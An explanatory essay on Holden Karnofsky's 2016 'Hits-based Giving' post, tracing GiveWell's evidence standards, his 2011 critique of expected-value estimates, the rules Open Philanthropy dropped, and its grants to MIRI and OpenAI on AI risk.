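# Holden Karnofsky's "Hits-based Giving" and Open Philanthropy's departure from GiveWell's standards

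## GiveWell's standards and the search for other ways to give, 2007 to 2016

Hits-based giving is an approach to philanthropy in which a funder pays for many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes, the hits, to justify funding them all. Holden Karnofsky described it under that name in an April 2016 blog post. At the time he led the Open Philanthropy Project, which chose grants for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna, and their foundation, Good Ventures. The project later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy, and in November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving.

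Karnofsky was an unlikely author for "Hits-based Giving." He had become known through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommended very few charities and sought strong evidence for each. He had also argued at length that donors should distrust claims of large impact based on rough estimates.

### What a charity had to show

Karnofsky graduated from Harvard with a degree in social studies in 2003 and went into the hedge fund industry, according to his entry in GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors*. He and his co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, who came from the same industry, belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who were trying to work out where to donate in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities published little about whether their programmes worked, and private foundations refused to share their findings when the friends asked. In 2007 Karnofsky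 and Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began researching charities full-time.

For years GiveWell looked for three things in a charity, listed in its *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, and room for more funding, meaning that the charity could put an extra donation to good use. According to GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014), a top charity also had to open itself to investigation and let GiveWell publish the results, including bad news. This fourth requirement grew out of the founders' own frustration.

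At first GiveWell invited charities to make their own case, but few could. The convincing evidence was about types of programme, such as handing out bed nets, and hardly any charities had data of their own that added much to it. So GiveWell reviewed the academic literature, listed programmes supported by strong trials, and looked for charities that ran those programmes and did little else.

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), GiveWell's first choice in 2011, shows how this worked in practice. AMF buys insecticide-treated nets and gives them to partner organisations, which distribute them in countries with malaria. The November 2015 version of GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2013) takes its basic estimate of the nets' effect from a 2004 review of 22 trials by Christian Lengeler. Five of those trials measured child deaths. Their combined result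 was 5.53 deaths averted per year for every 1,000 children under five covered by a distribution, or roughly one life for every 180 children protected for a year.

GiveWell then asked how much less effective a real distribution would be than a trial. Trial staff had gone door to door, hung nets over beds and mended torn ones, which no mass campaign does. Even so, most trials reported that only 60 to 80% of people used their nets. In one trial, households reported 85% usage, but surprise visits found 70 to 73%. Child mortality had also fallen since the trials, leaving fewer deaths to prevent. GiveWell adjusted for that and for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, and assumed that a net lasts 2.22 years on average. Its best guess was $7,500 per life saved.

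GiveWell also gave a lower figure of about $3,000, which counted possible benefits to children's development. The main evidence for those benefits was a retrospective study of malaria eradication in the Americas, a kind of study that GiveWell said it was very hesitant to use. Since counting them lowered the figure from $7,500 to $3,000, they made up 60% of the estimated value. Even this leading example of evidence-backed giving relied on a judgment call, and GiveWell told readers not to take either number literally.

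A later example from GiveWell (2021) traces the whole chain for $4,500 given to AMF for nets in Guinea. The money delivers about 1,001 nets, of which people use 795. At 1.8 people per net, that protects 1,431 people. About 12 of them would otherwise die each year, from any cause, and the nets cut this to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that the nets last, they save 1.3 lives. GiveWell then subtracted 0.3 because other funders, seeing the gap filled, would move some of their money elsewhere, which leaves one life saved.

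AMF itself also had to meet GiveWell's standards as an organisation. AMF required its partners to survey 5% of households every six months for two and a half years after a distribution. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2015) recorded which surveys had come in late and which partner had lost its photographs. It also assessed AMF's room for more funding. AMF held about $18.5 million, and its possible further distributions would cost roughly $100 million beyond that.

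### The 2011 argument against literal expected value

GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with nets had risen steadily as it investigated further. In one of its first blog posts, GiveWell used a single study and a price of $10 per net to estimate that cost at about $200. It soon raised the estimate to between $500 and $2,000. Karnofsky came to think that such estimates normally get worse with further investigation, and he gave the formal reason in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

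The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky argued against donors who estimated this figure for each charity, often by multiplying several guesses together, and gave to the charity with the highest estimate. One of his examples was the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, since any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

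Karnofsky started with the familiar point that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars should not outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average rating, which was then 3.66. A beer therefore needed many good reviews to score far above the average. With one five-star review it would score 3.78, and with a hundred it would score 4.88.

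For charities, Karnofsky replaced the imaginary reviews with a prior: a probability distribution for how much good an action does, which the donor holds before seeing any estimate for this one. Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and that the estimate's error is normal too. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Because the prior mean is zero, this reduces to:

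adjusted estimate = raw estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Karnofsky started with a raw estimate of 10 and a prior with a standard deviation of 1, then varied the estimate's error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the estimate that survives | Adjusted estimate |
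|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

The formula reduces an estimate less when solid evidence narrows its error. A charity with an estimate of 3 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 2.4, while a charity with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3 has an adjusted value of only 1. The donor should therefore prefer the first, although its raw estimate is less than a third as high.

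Extravagant claims fare worse if the error grows with the claim. When an estimate X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X rises. Karnofsky used this against "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, if refused, to harm an unimaginably large number of people. A donor who discounts the threat by 99.99% still pays if the number is big enough, but under the formula a bigger threat deserves less attention. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a philosopher's blog post, welcomed the result because it separates a well-established risk, such as an asteroid strike, from a made-up percentage for a frightening future technology.

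Much depends on the prior, though, and Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully say what it should be. He trusted his intuition to draw on more information than any formula he could write down. A commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the choice of prior matters, using a published estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. He assumed that the estimate described a programme in the top 5%. The expected cost per life is then about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

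The philosopher Toby Ord, of the donors' group Giving What We Can, raised a deeper objection in the same comments. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but said that a normal or log-normal prior was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. This seems to be the central disagreement. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives an action worth 10 almost no probability, so it sharply lowers an estimate of 10. A prior that allows a few actions to do far more good than the rest would lower it less.

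Ord also complained that the post treated two questions as one: whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. Amodei replied that expected value was a fine goal but often a misleading working method, because people cannot compute it well. Karnofsky kept the goal, and thought that a donor who preferred strong evidence would usually do more good than one who followed the highest estimate.

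He soon had an example of the error he was worried about. GiveWell had relied on *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a standard reference on the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. When GiveWell's staff examined its estimate for deworming in 2011, they found mistakes that had thrown the published figure off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017).

### A donor with billions

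Three weeks after the post on expected value, Karnofsky announced GiveWell Labs, a project that would look well beyond GiveWell's usual charities and consider any giving opportunity in any sector. It would take about a quarter of the staff's research time. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance, he wrote in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011).

GiveWell looked for other ways to give in large part because of large donors. In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) explained that GiveWell's list of recommended charities suited people who gave less than $1 million a year. Because he never knew how much money a recommendation would bring in, he could recommend only charities that could use almost any amount. Someone giving millions could pay for an entire project, including one that would not otherwise exist.

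Tuna and Moskovitz had even more to give, a fortune of several billion dollars, and meant to give most of it away within their lifetimes. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had found GiveWell through a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and joined its board in April 2011. That December Good Ventures gave $500,000 to AMF, and Tuna said in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* that it would also fund groups outside GiveWell's top charities. By June 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped (Karnofsky 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*), though each kept control of its own money.

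The criteria for GiveWell Labs already departed from GiveWell's standards. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) put "upside" first, meaning the chance that a project would go extremely well, and remarked that simply delivering bed nets had little of it. A high likelihood of success came second. He preferred projects with both, but a project strong on either could qualify. In the same post he linked to his argument about expected value and repeated that he would not rank projects by estimated good done. So he had begun to relax the demand for proof while still rejecting the expected-value calculations that other people used to justify doing so.

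GiveWell was also running out of charities to recommend. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that after more than three years of searching, he did not expect to find more top charities in the near future. Only a small set of programmes, nearly all in health and nutrition, had strong evidence, and large funders often delivered those through governments. When he asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money, he was surprised that they tended to ask what he would like to fund. He concluded that funders, more than charities, set the agenda. This meant that a foundation with billions to spend first had to choose its agenda well.

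Most foundations made that choice "from the heart", according to GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection*, a post of May 2012, and applied their critical thinking only afterwards. Yet GiveWell guessed that the choice of cause accounted for most of the difference between one philanthropist's results and another's. It set out to compare causes by three criteria:

- Importance: how many people a problem affects, and how deeply.
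- Neglectedness: how little other funders are doing about it.
- Tractability: whether money can achieve progress.

Coefficient Giving now illustrates neglectedness with medical research. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, so tuberculosis gets less than a tenth as much funding per death. Tractability can depend on timing. GiveWell's *Our writeup on criminal justice reform* reported that reform in the United States had become a higher priority because low crime, tight budgets and new interest among conservatives seemed to have created an unusual political opportunity. In July 2014 Good Ventures gave $3 million to a Pew project in that field. No trial like those used to test bed nets could have measured the value of a change in sentencing law or shown whether a grant would bring one about.

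This way of working required different staff, so GiveWell's *Deep investigations of new causes* proposed the role of program officer, who would work full-time on one cause and get to know its people and organisations far better than a general researcher could.

The two kinds of work also appealed to different people. Karnofsky (2013) observed in *GiveWell’s Plan for 2013* that a sizable part of GiveWell's audience seemed to value the traditional charities and care little for the new causes. In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant open to any cause and open about its reasoning. He added that the project was only a brand for the moment, and that its staff were employed by either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

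By 2016 most of the staff worked on either GiveWell or the Open Philanthropy Project, and by about the middle of that year the leaders had begun to plan a separation. It took effect on 1 June 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets to a new company for $2.65 million, and 15 employees, including Karnofsky, moved to it. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) gave two reasons related to GiveWell's standards. People who knew GiveWell kept misunderstanding what the new project wanted from its grantees, and he did not want the project's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness.

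In the spring of 2016 that split was still a year away. Karnofsky had criteria for choosing a cause, but they did not cover how much evidence a program officer should demand before making a particular grant, or how many failures to accept. He took up those questions in April.

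## What the April 2016 post argued

In *Hits-Based Giving*, Karnofsky (2016) set no minimum for evidence and no limit on failures. He wrote on Open Philanthropy's blog on 4 April that the organization would support work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. Readers who had followed him from GiveWell would expect stricter standards, so he spent most of the post on the rules he was dropping and what would replace them.

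### Two grants of $1 million

Karnofsky began with a simplified choice between two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, he counted the two as equally promising. Most funders he had met held firm views on whether to take big risks or stick to proven work. He had no preference, and would choose whichever had the higher expected value in a given case.

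The arithmetic is right, but the 10% is an estimate. If the true chance is 2%, the gamble prevents only 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth as many as the safe grant. Karnofsky did not work through this variant. The decision depends on telling a 10% chance from a 2% chance, and it is hard to see how a funder could reliably do that in advance for a project that nobody has tried before.

Such errors may also tend in one direction, as Karnofsky had argued in 2011 when he proposed shrinking estimates that rest on weak evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a version of the post rewritten around the time of the 2025 renaming, keeps the example but adds that staff suspect their models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. They treat this as a practical reason to favour safer grants, even when a riskier one looks better on paper, which revives much of the 2011 argument.

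### Why long shots might be worth more

The example gives no reason to favour risk, so Karnofsky also had to argue that long shots often have the higher expected value. He began with history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries, now commonly regarded as the start of the Green Revolution. He quoted Wikipedia, which credits the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. According to Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. In Steve Teles's account, conservative donors spent heavily on long-term goals whose success nobody could predict, and eventually changed how the legal profession works.

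Probably none of these could have met GiveWell's standards beforehand. In a talk that GiveWell (2017) published as a transcript, Karnofsky said that if the Rockefeller Foundation had had a proof that its research would work, "the proof would have been wrong."

Three famous successes reveal little about how often such bets pay off if people remember the successes and forget the failures. Karnofsky raised this concern about survivorship bias in a footnote. He replied that he had not drawn his examples from a huge field, because before the gifts, each philanthropist would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent funders interested in their issue. Later in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that an early scan of 100 claimed successes had surprised him. Enough of them came from the very few largest foundations that he doubted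 they were just the lucky few from an enormous sample.

This answers the worry about the number of funders, but not the one about the number of grants. A large foundation makes many grants, and a list of its successes leaves out the rest. Karnofsky more or less conceded this in the 2017 talk, when he said he was sure there were "lots of failures for each success."

The larger the hit, the less the missing failures matter. By a rough calculation that is not Karnofsky's but uses his benchmark of 500 deaths prevented per $1 million, saving a billion lives would justify $2 trillion of failed grants. If Rockefeller money is credited with only 1% of those lives, that is still 10 million, enough to justify $20 billion of failures. So if the usual account of the Green Revolution is even roughly right, the missing failures do little to weaken the claim that risky philanthropy has been worth the money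 overall. That claim depends more on how much of the credit belongs to the funder.

But a funder starting out in 2016 needed to know the odds of finding the next Green Revolution, which three examples cannot show. That December, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question.

Karnofsky's next reason was that philanthropists can do things other institutions cannot. Even the richest tend to have less money than governments or investors, but they do not have to make a profit or justify their spending to a wide audience. They can therefore pay for untested ideas, work that will take decades, and projects whose importance only a specialist would recognise. A philanthropist who backs only safe projects wastes much of that freedom.

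However, the same freedom removes a check. In the essay announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledged that philanthropy has poor feedback loops. A company that never turns a profit eventually closes, and investors who choose well end up with more capital to invest, but no similar mechanism moves charitable money towards the people who spend it best.

Karnofsky's last reason was that hits-based giving resembles venture capital. He pointed readers to *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012), an essay by Paul Graham of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Graham put the total value of the companies it had funded at around $10 billion, with Dropbox and Airbnb making up about three quarters of that. If a big winner returns 10,000 times the stake, then for each winner an investor can back a thousand companies that return nothing and still get back about ten times the total invested.

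Graham also argued that the best start-up ideas look bad at first, because someone else would already have acted on an obviously good one. He added that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad really are bad. After about two years, he could tell from a company's value whether he had picked a winner, whereas a philanthropist may wait decades and has no single measure of success.

Grants can also do large-scale harm, whereas an investor usually loses at most the money invested. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, found that the arguments for thinking a few interventions do vastly more good than the rest can also support a few doing vastly more harm. In Karnofsky's example, the gamble either saves lives or does nothing. If it also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall by half, from 500 to 250 lives saved.

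Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his historical cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. Whether one of them, the conservative legal movement, counts as a hit depends on the reader's politics. Coefficient Giving has since replaced it with the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, a nonprofit, funded Jonas Salk's research on the vaccine despite scepticism among scientists.

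### The rules he dropped

Karnofsky then went through seven rules that he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for this kind of giving. He judged each by whether it was compatible with the best imaginable grants, those resembling the Green Revolution, and dropped any rule that would systematically discourage them.

This test counts the hits that a rule would block but ignores the bad grants the rule would prevent. A rule that blocked one hit and a thousand harmful or useless projects would fail the test, even though a funder might do more good by keeping the rule.

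Karnofsky argued against requiring strong evidence because producing it usually takes a long and well-funded effort. By the time an idea has strong evidence behind it, others have already explored and funded it, so a new funder adds less. Some work, such as influencing policy or doing basic research, is also hard to test in any way that predicts results. The rule against seeking a high probability of success follows from this, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify calling a large success likely.

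Karnofsky also refused to defer to expert opinion or conventional wisdom, though he wanted to know both. He thought it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with Open Philanthropy. When experts disagreed, he was willing to pick a side after studying the arguments.

This view drew on what he saw as a mistake of his own. In Open Philanthropy's document on his changes of mind, he recalled that for years he had taken the lack of expert support for worries about advanced AI as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he came to think that most researchers were simply uninterested in the question. The lesson is fair, but one case doesn't show how often experts ignore an idea because it deserves to be ignored.

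Karnofsky had some sympathy for avoiding controversial causes, because people should be less confident when intelligent, well-meaning opponents disagree with them, and because it is wasteful for two groups to spend money cancelling each other out. He thought these points gave some reason to prefer GiveWell's top charities. But he expected many hits to come from changing social norms or decision-makers' minds, which means opposing somebody. The pill, for example, was highly controversial at first. He thought this controversy was why governments and other funders had neglected the research, and so why McCormick's money mattered so much.

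Giving up full written justification was a sharper break with GiveWell, where a charity had to let outsiders see the case for and against it. Karnofsky feared that staff who were thinking about the public write-up would avoid grants that were hard to explain. His example was work on macroeconomic policy, parts of which he thought other funders neglected partly because the subject was so complicated. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff argue for a grant in an internal document, which other staff prepared for publication after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

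The rule about conflicts of interest and echo chambers took Karnofsky the longest to dismiss. He and many of his colleagues belonged to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and he lived with friends who shared this interest. Program officers often had close ties to the people best placed to advise them or receive their grants, since Open Philanthropy had deliberately hired people with strong connections. If he had barred his friends from advising him or seeking funding, he would have lost ideas from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He considered that loss unacceptable because the few best projects might account for most of the organisation's impact.

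Karnofsky instead proposed safeguards under which staff would disclose their connections to the decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, ask how friendships might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues with no ties to the people involved.

The argument about social ties between funder and grantee is probably the weakest part of the post. Karnofsky wrote that such ties would be a major problem for a funder seeking the best-evidenced grants, but that the drawbacks for a hits-based funder were "less clear." The reverse seems more likely, though this objection doesn't come from a published critic. Outsiders can check strong evidence even if the funder and the grantee are friends, but a grant based on judgment has little other support if friendship has distorted that judgment.

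Open Philanthropy has updated the post since 2016. According to a footnote, it did so because, as of August 2017, it no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations. That policy change came a few months after the grant to OpenAI. The safeguards had only ever promised disclosure to decision-makers, but the change made it harder for outsiders to judge how well they were working.

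The last rule Karnofsky dropped was to avoid looking overconfident and underinformed. He described the ideal hit as an extremely important idea whose potential most of the world does not see. Such an idea would lack clear evidence and meet scepticism or strong opposition. He therefore expected outsiders to conclude that Open Philanthropy had made a poor decision inside an intellectual bubble. He admitted that they might be right, however hard his staff tried to consider other views.

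### What took their place

Karnofsky offered working principles for choosing grants in place of these rules, but admitted that he did not know enough about the people behind past hits to say much with confidence. He kept importance, neglectedness and tractability as the main criteria. Ideally, staff would assign a probability to every outcome. In practice, they would use the best plausible case as a rough guide to importance and the worst plausible case as a guide to how cautious to be.

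Karnofsky's 2011 post gave him reason to be wary of judging projects by their best case, which leaves out the probability of success and favours the most extravagant goals. He defended the approach by arguing that goals often turn out to be far more achievable than they first appear. He added that if successes are rare anyway, it matters a great deal whether the funder was aiming at something merely worthwhile or at something enormous.

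Hits-based giving therefore depends heavily on knowledge. A funder who knows a field only superficially may back exciting projects that others would have funded anyway, or that better-informed funders turned down for good reasons. To address Graham's warning about bad ideas, Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would hire people who knew a cause deeply, or build close trust with those who did. It would learn what other funders in the field were doing and hesitate over anything that suited them. If an idea fitted conventional wisdom or served a rich interest group, staff should ask why nobody had funded it yet.

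He also wanted as few people as possible to make the decisions. He thought a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to produce anything extraordinary. Karnofsky and Tuna still had to approve each grant, but their long-term aim was to leave strategy to the people who knew most, such as Chloe Cockburn on criminal justice and Lewis Bollard on farm animal welfare.

By the time of the 2017 talk that GiveWell transcribed, each program officer aimed to spend about 50% of the money on grants that Karnofsky and Tuna found convincing, and 40% on grants that the two could imagine finding convincing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% on any grant, even one that made no sense to Karnofsky and Tuna.

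Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to grantees. He preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions and let them decide how to use it, rather than pay unremarkable organisations to carry out his plans. In his ideal grant, a trusted specialist is very excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. Karnofsky finds the idea strange at first, but the specialist has already considered the weaknesses he asks about.

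In principle, that kind of knowledge could replace the evidence he had demanded in his 2011 post. The formula in that post discounts an estimate according to its likely error and does not require a clinical trial, so a program officer's judgment deserves as much weight as a good study if it is accurate enough. But it is hard to find out how accurate it is. Lengeler's review of bed nets combined trials that anyone could inspect, whereas Open Philanthropy in 2016 was only beginning to give on a large scale and had few results against which to check its program officers' hunches.

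Karnofsky had once shared this doubt. According to Open Philanthropy's document, in 2007 he thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that good ideas came from many rounds of trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting. Historical examples later moderated his view. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the American defence research agency DARPA had all produced great value with very little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple logic to reach many positions that now look far ahead of their time, such as equal rights for women. When Karnofsky looked up famous scientists to see how often they were badly wrong outside their own subjects, he found fewer cases than he expected.

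These examples have the same weakness as the Green Revolution example, because laboratories and thinkers that were mostly wrong seldom become famous. Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive" but still thought that much of the effective altruism community gave too little weight to feedback.

Besides a specialist's enthusiasm, Coefficient Giving now looks for grantees with strong track records, and it does not fund a project if staff are unsure what success would look like. The 2016 list includes neither requirement, although the new version keeps many of the original principles.

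### Openness and arrogance

Karnofsky had given up on convincing everyone, but he promised a more modest kind of openness. For each decision, Open Philanthropy would try to set out the main pros and cons, the most important premises, the process it had followed, and what a reader could do to reach a confident opinion. On criminal justice, for example, it would explain Cockburn's role and why it had chosen her, but would not document her years of conversations. Karnofsky conceded that these write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give a stranger enough reason to trust the conclusion. He thought they suited major philanthropists, who have time to study a question, better than ordinary donors. Less than a year later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) acknowledged frustration among effective altruists over how Open Philanthropy dealt with public debate.

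He also tried to distinguish a hits-based attitude from arrogance, by which he meant holding overconfident views after too little investigation. Both can lead someone to put a lot of money into an unpopular idea without strong evidence. But arrogant people, he wrote, act as if certain, jump to conclusions, and at worst deceive or coerce others because they believe their ends justify it. Open Philanthropy would state its doubts, study the case against its own ideas, and follow ordinary ethics.

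Outsiders can observe some of this, and honest conduct is worth insisting on whether or not the funder is right. But it is weak evidence of good judgment, because a modest, diligent and honest funder can still believe that its projects have a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 2%.

Such a funder would also be slow to discover the mistake from its results. Suppose it makes ten independent grants and all ten fail. That happens about 35% of the time if each grant's true chance of success is 10%, and about 82% of the time if it is 2%, so the failures should lower an observer's confidence in the 10% figure without ruling it out. Fifty straight failures would be much stronger evidence, because the probabilities are then about 0.5% and 36%. By then the funder has spent $50 million, at $1 million a grant, and may have waited many years to learn that the grants failed.

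Forecasts can give staff earlier feedback on their judgment. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was asking staff to include predictions about each grant, with probabilities, in its internal write-ups. Coefficient Giving now tracks its forecasts, which lets staff check whether events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This works best for events that come soon and are easy to verify. Staff can learn within a year or two whether a grantee hired the researchers it promised to, but they may never learn whether those researchers prevented a pandemic.

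## AI grants made on this reasoning, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016, a month after "Hits-based Giving," Karnofsky made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy and cited the philosophy of that post as his reason. Four years earlier, he had argued that donors would probably help the best-known charity in the field more by withholding their money than by giving it.

### From critic to funder

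That charity was the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff thought someone might build an AI far more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. They believed such a system would pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it, and that almost any goal not carefully matched to human values would end in disaster. The institute therefore wanted to work out the theory of a "Friendly" AI first.

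Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that this plan was itself dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that an AI was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An "agent" would act on the highest-scoring option itself. Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored the tool design, which he considered safer.

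Karnofsky assumed that experts had a strong counterargument to the institute's case, and he suspected it was the tool idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a test of this, because it made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss the book. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's document that it instead drew wide and often favourable attention, that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, accepted the central problem, and that no researcher he came across replied with anything like the tool argument. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

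That was a fair reason to stop believing that a refutation existed but was hidden. It did not show that a grant could reduce the danger, and Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that doubt about this had long been his biggest reservation. He saw at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk.

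Karnofsky's 10% figure separates his case from Pascal's Mugging, where the probability is vanishingly small, but it is only the chance that the technology arrives. The expected value of a grant also depends on how likely the technology is to go badly and how much the grant would lower that likelihood. Karnofsky had only rough impressions of both. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, and warned that a funder trying to do good in this field could easily do harm.

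Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017 it added $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one review by a machine learning researcher, unnamed but highly regarded in the field. The reviewer strongly praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of opinion among its technical advisers, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable."

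Few grants follow the 2016 post as closely as this one to MIRI. Open Philanthropy doubted the work's value but funded it because one well-qualified person thought it might be a hit. Relying on one enthusiast is a problem because a funder who asks enough experts will eventually find one. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

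In March 2017, seven months before the larger MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy awarded eight times as much to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit: $30 million in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a different proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

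The seat was the main reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company or nonprofit that was trying to build transformative AI, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It told readers surprised by the size of its grant to OpenAI that it would "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact."

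The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties matter to the reasoning as well as to appearances, because Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding, but an outsider cannot tell how strong the case would have looked without advice from the grantee's own staff.

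Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disputed some people's view that the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a donor looking at the field a year later would take that support as a consensus that OpenAI was good for safety.

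Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed the endorsement. One also pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was in pledges rather than in the bank, so $30 million might have mattered a good deal. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because the grant would then have helped expand an organisation he thought was increasing the danger.

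His last point, that the grant sped up AI development and left less time to make the technology safe, became the main criticism of it. Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and could have raised money elsewhere, perhaps by turning to investors sooner. They think the influence was worth having because even a small improvement in how a leading lab handled safety would outweigh a tiny increase in its speed. This is plausible if the grant affected OpenAI's speed only through the money. If the endorsement also led talented people who worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, the grant may have sped up the work much more than $30 million alone would have, though some of those people worked on safety.

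Open Philanthropy had set itself questions that bear on this dispute: whether the partnership had produced concrete changes at OpenAI or in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and whether OpenAI's leaders still agreed with Open Philanthropy on the main risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. It does not seem to have published any of these reviews, and its page on the grant still linked to none in April 2024.

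Open Philanthropy's judgment of OpenAI's importance was excellent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became one of the most important companies in the world. Open Philanthropy also sought influence over the company through a board seat, but how well this worked is much less clear. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the same year that Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year.

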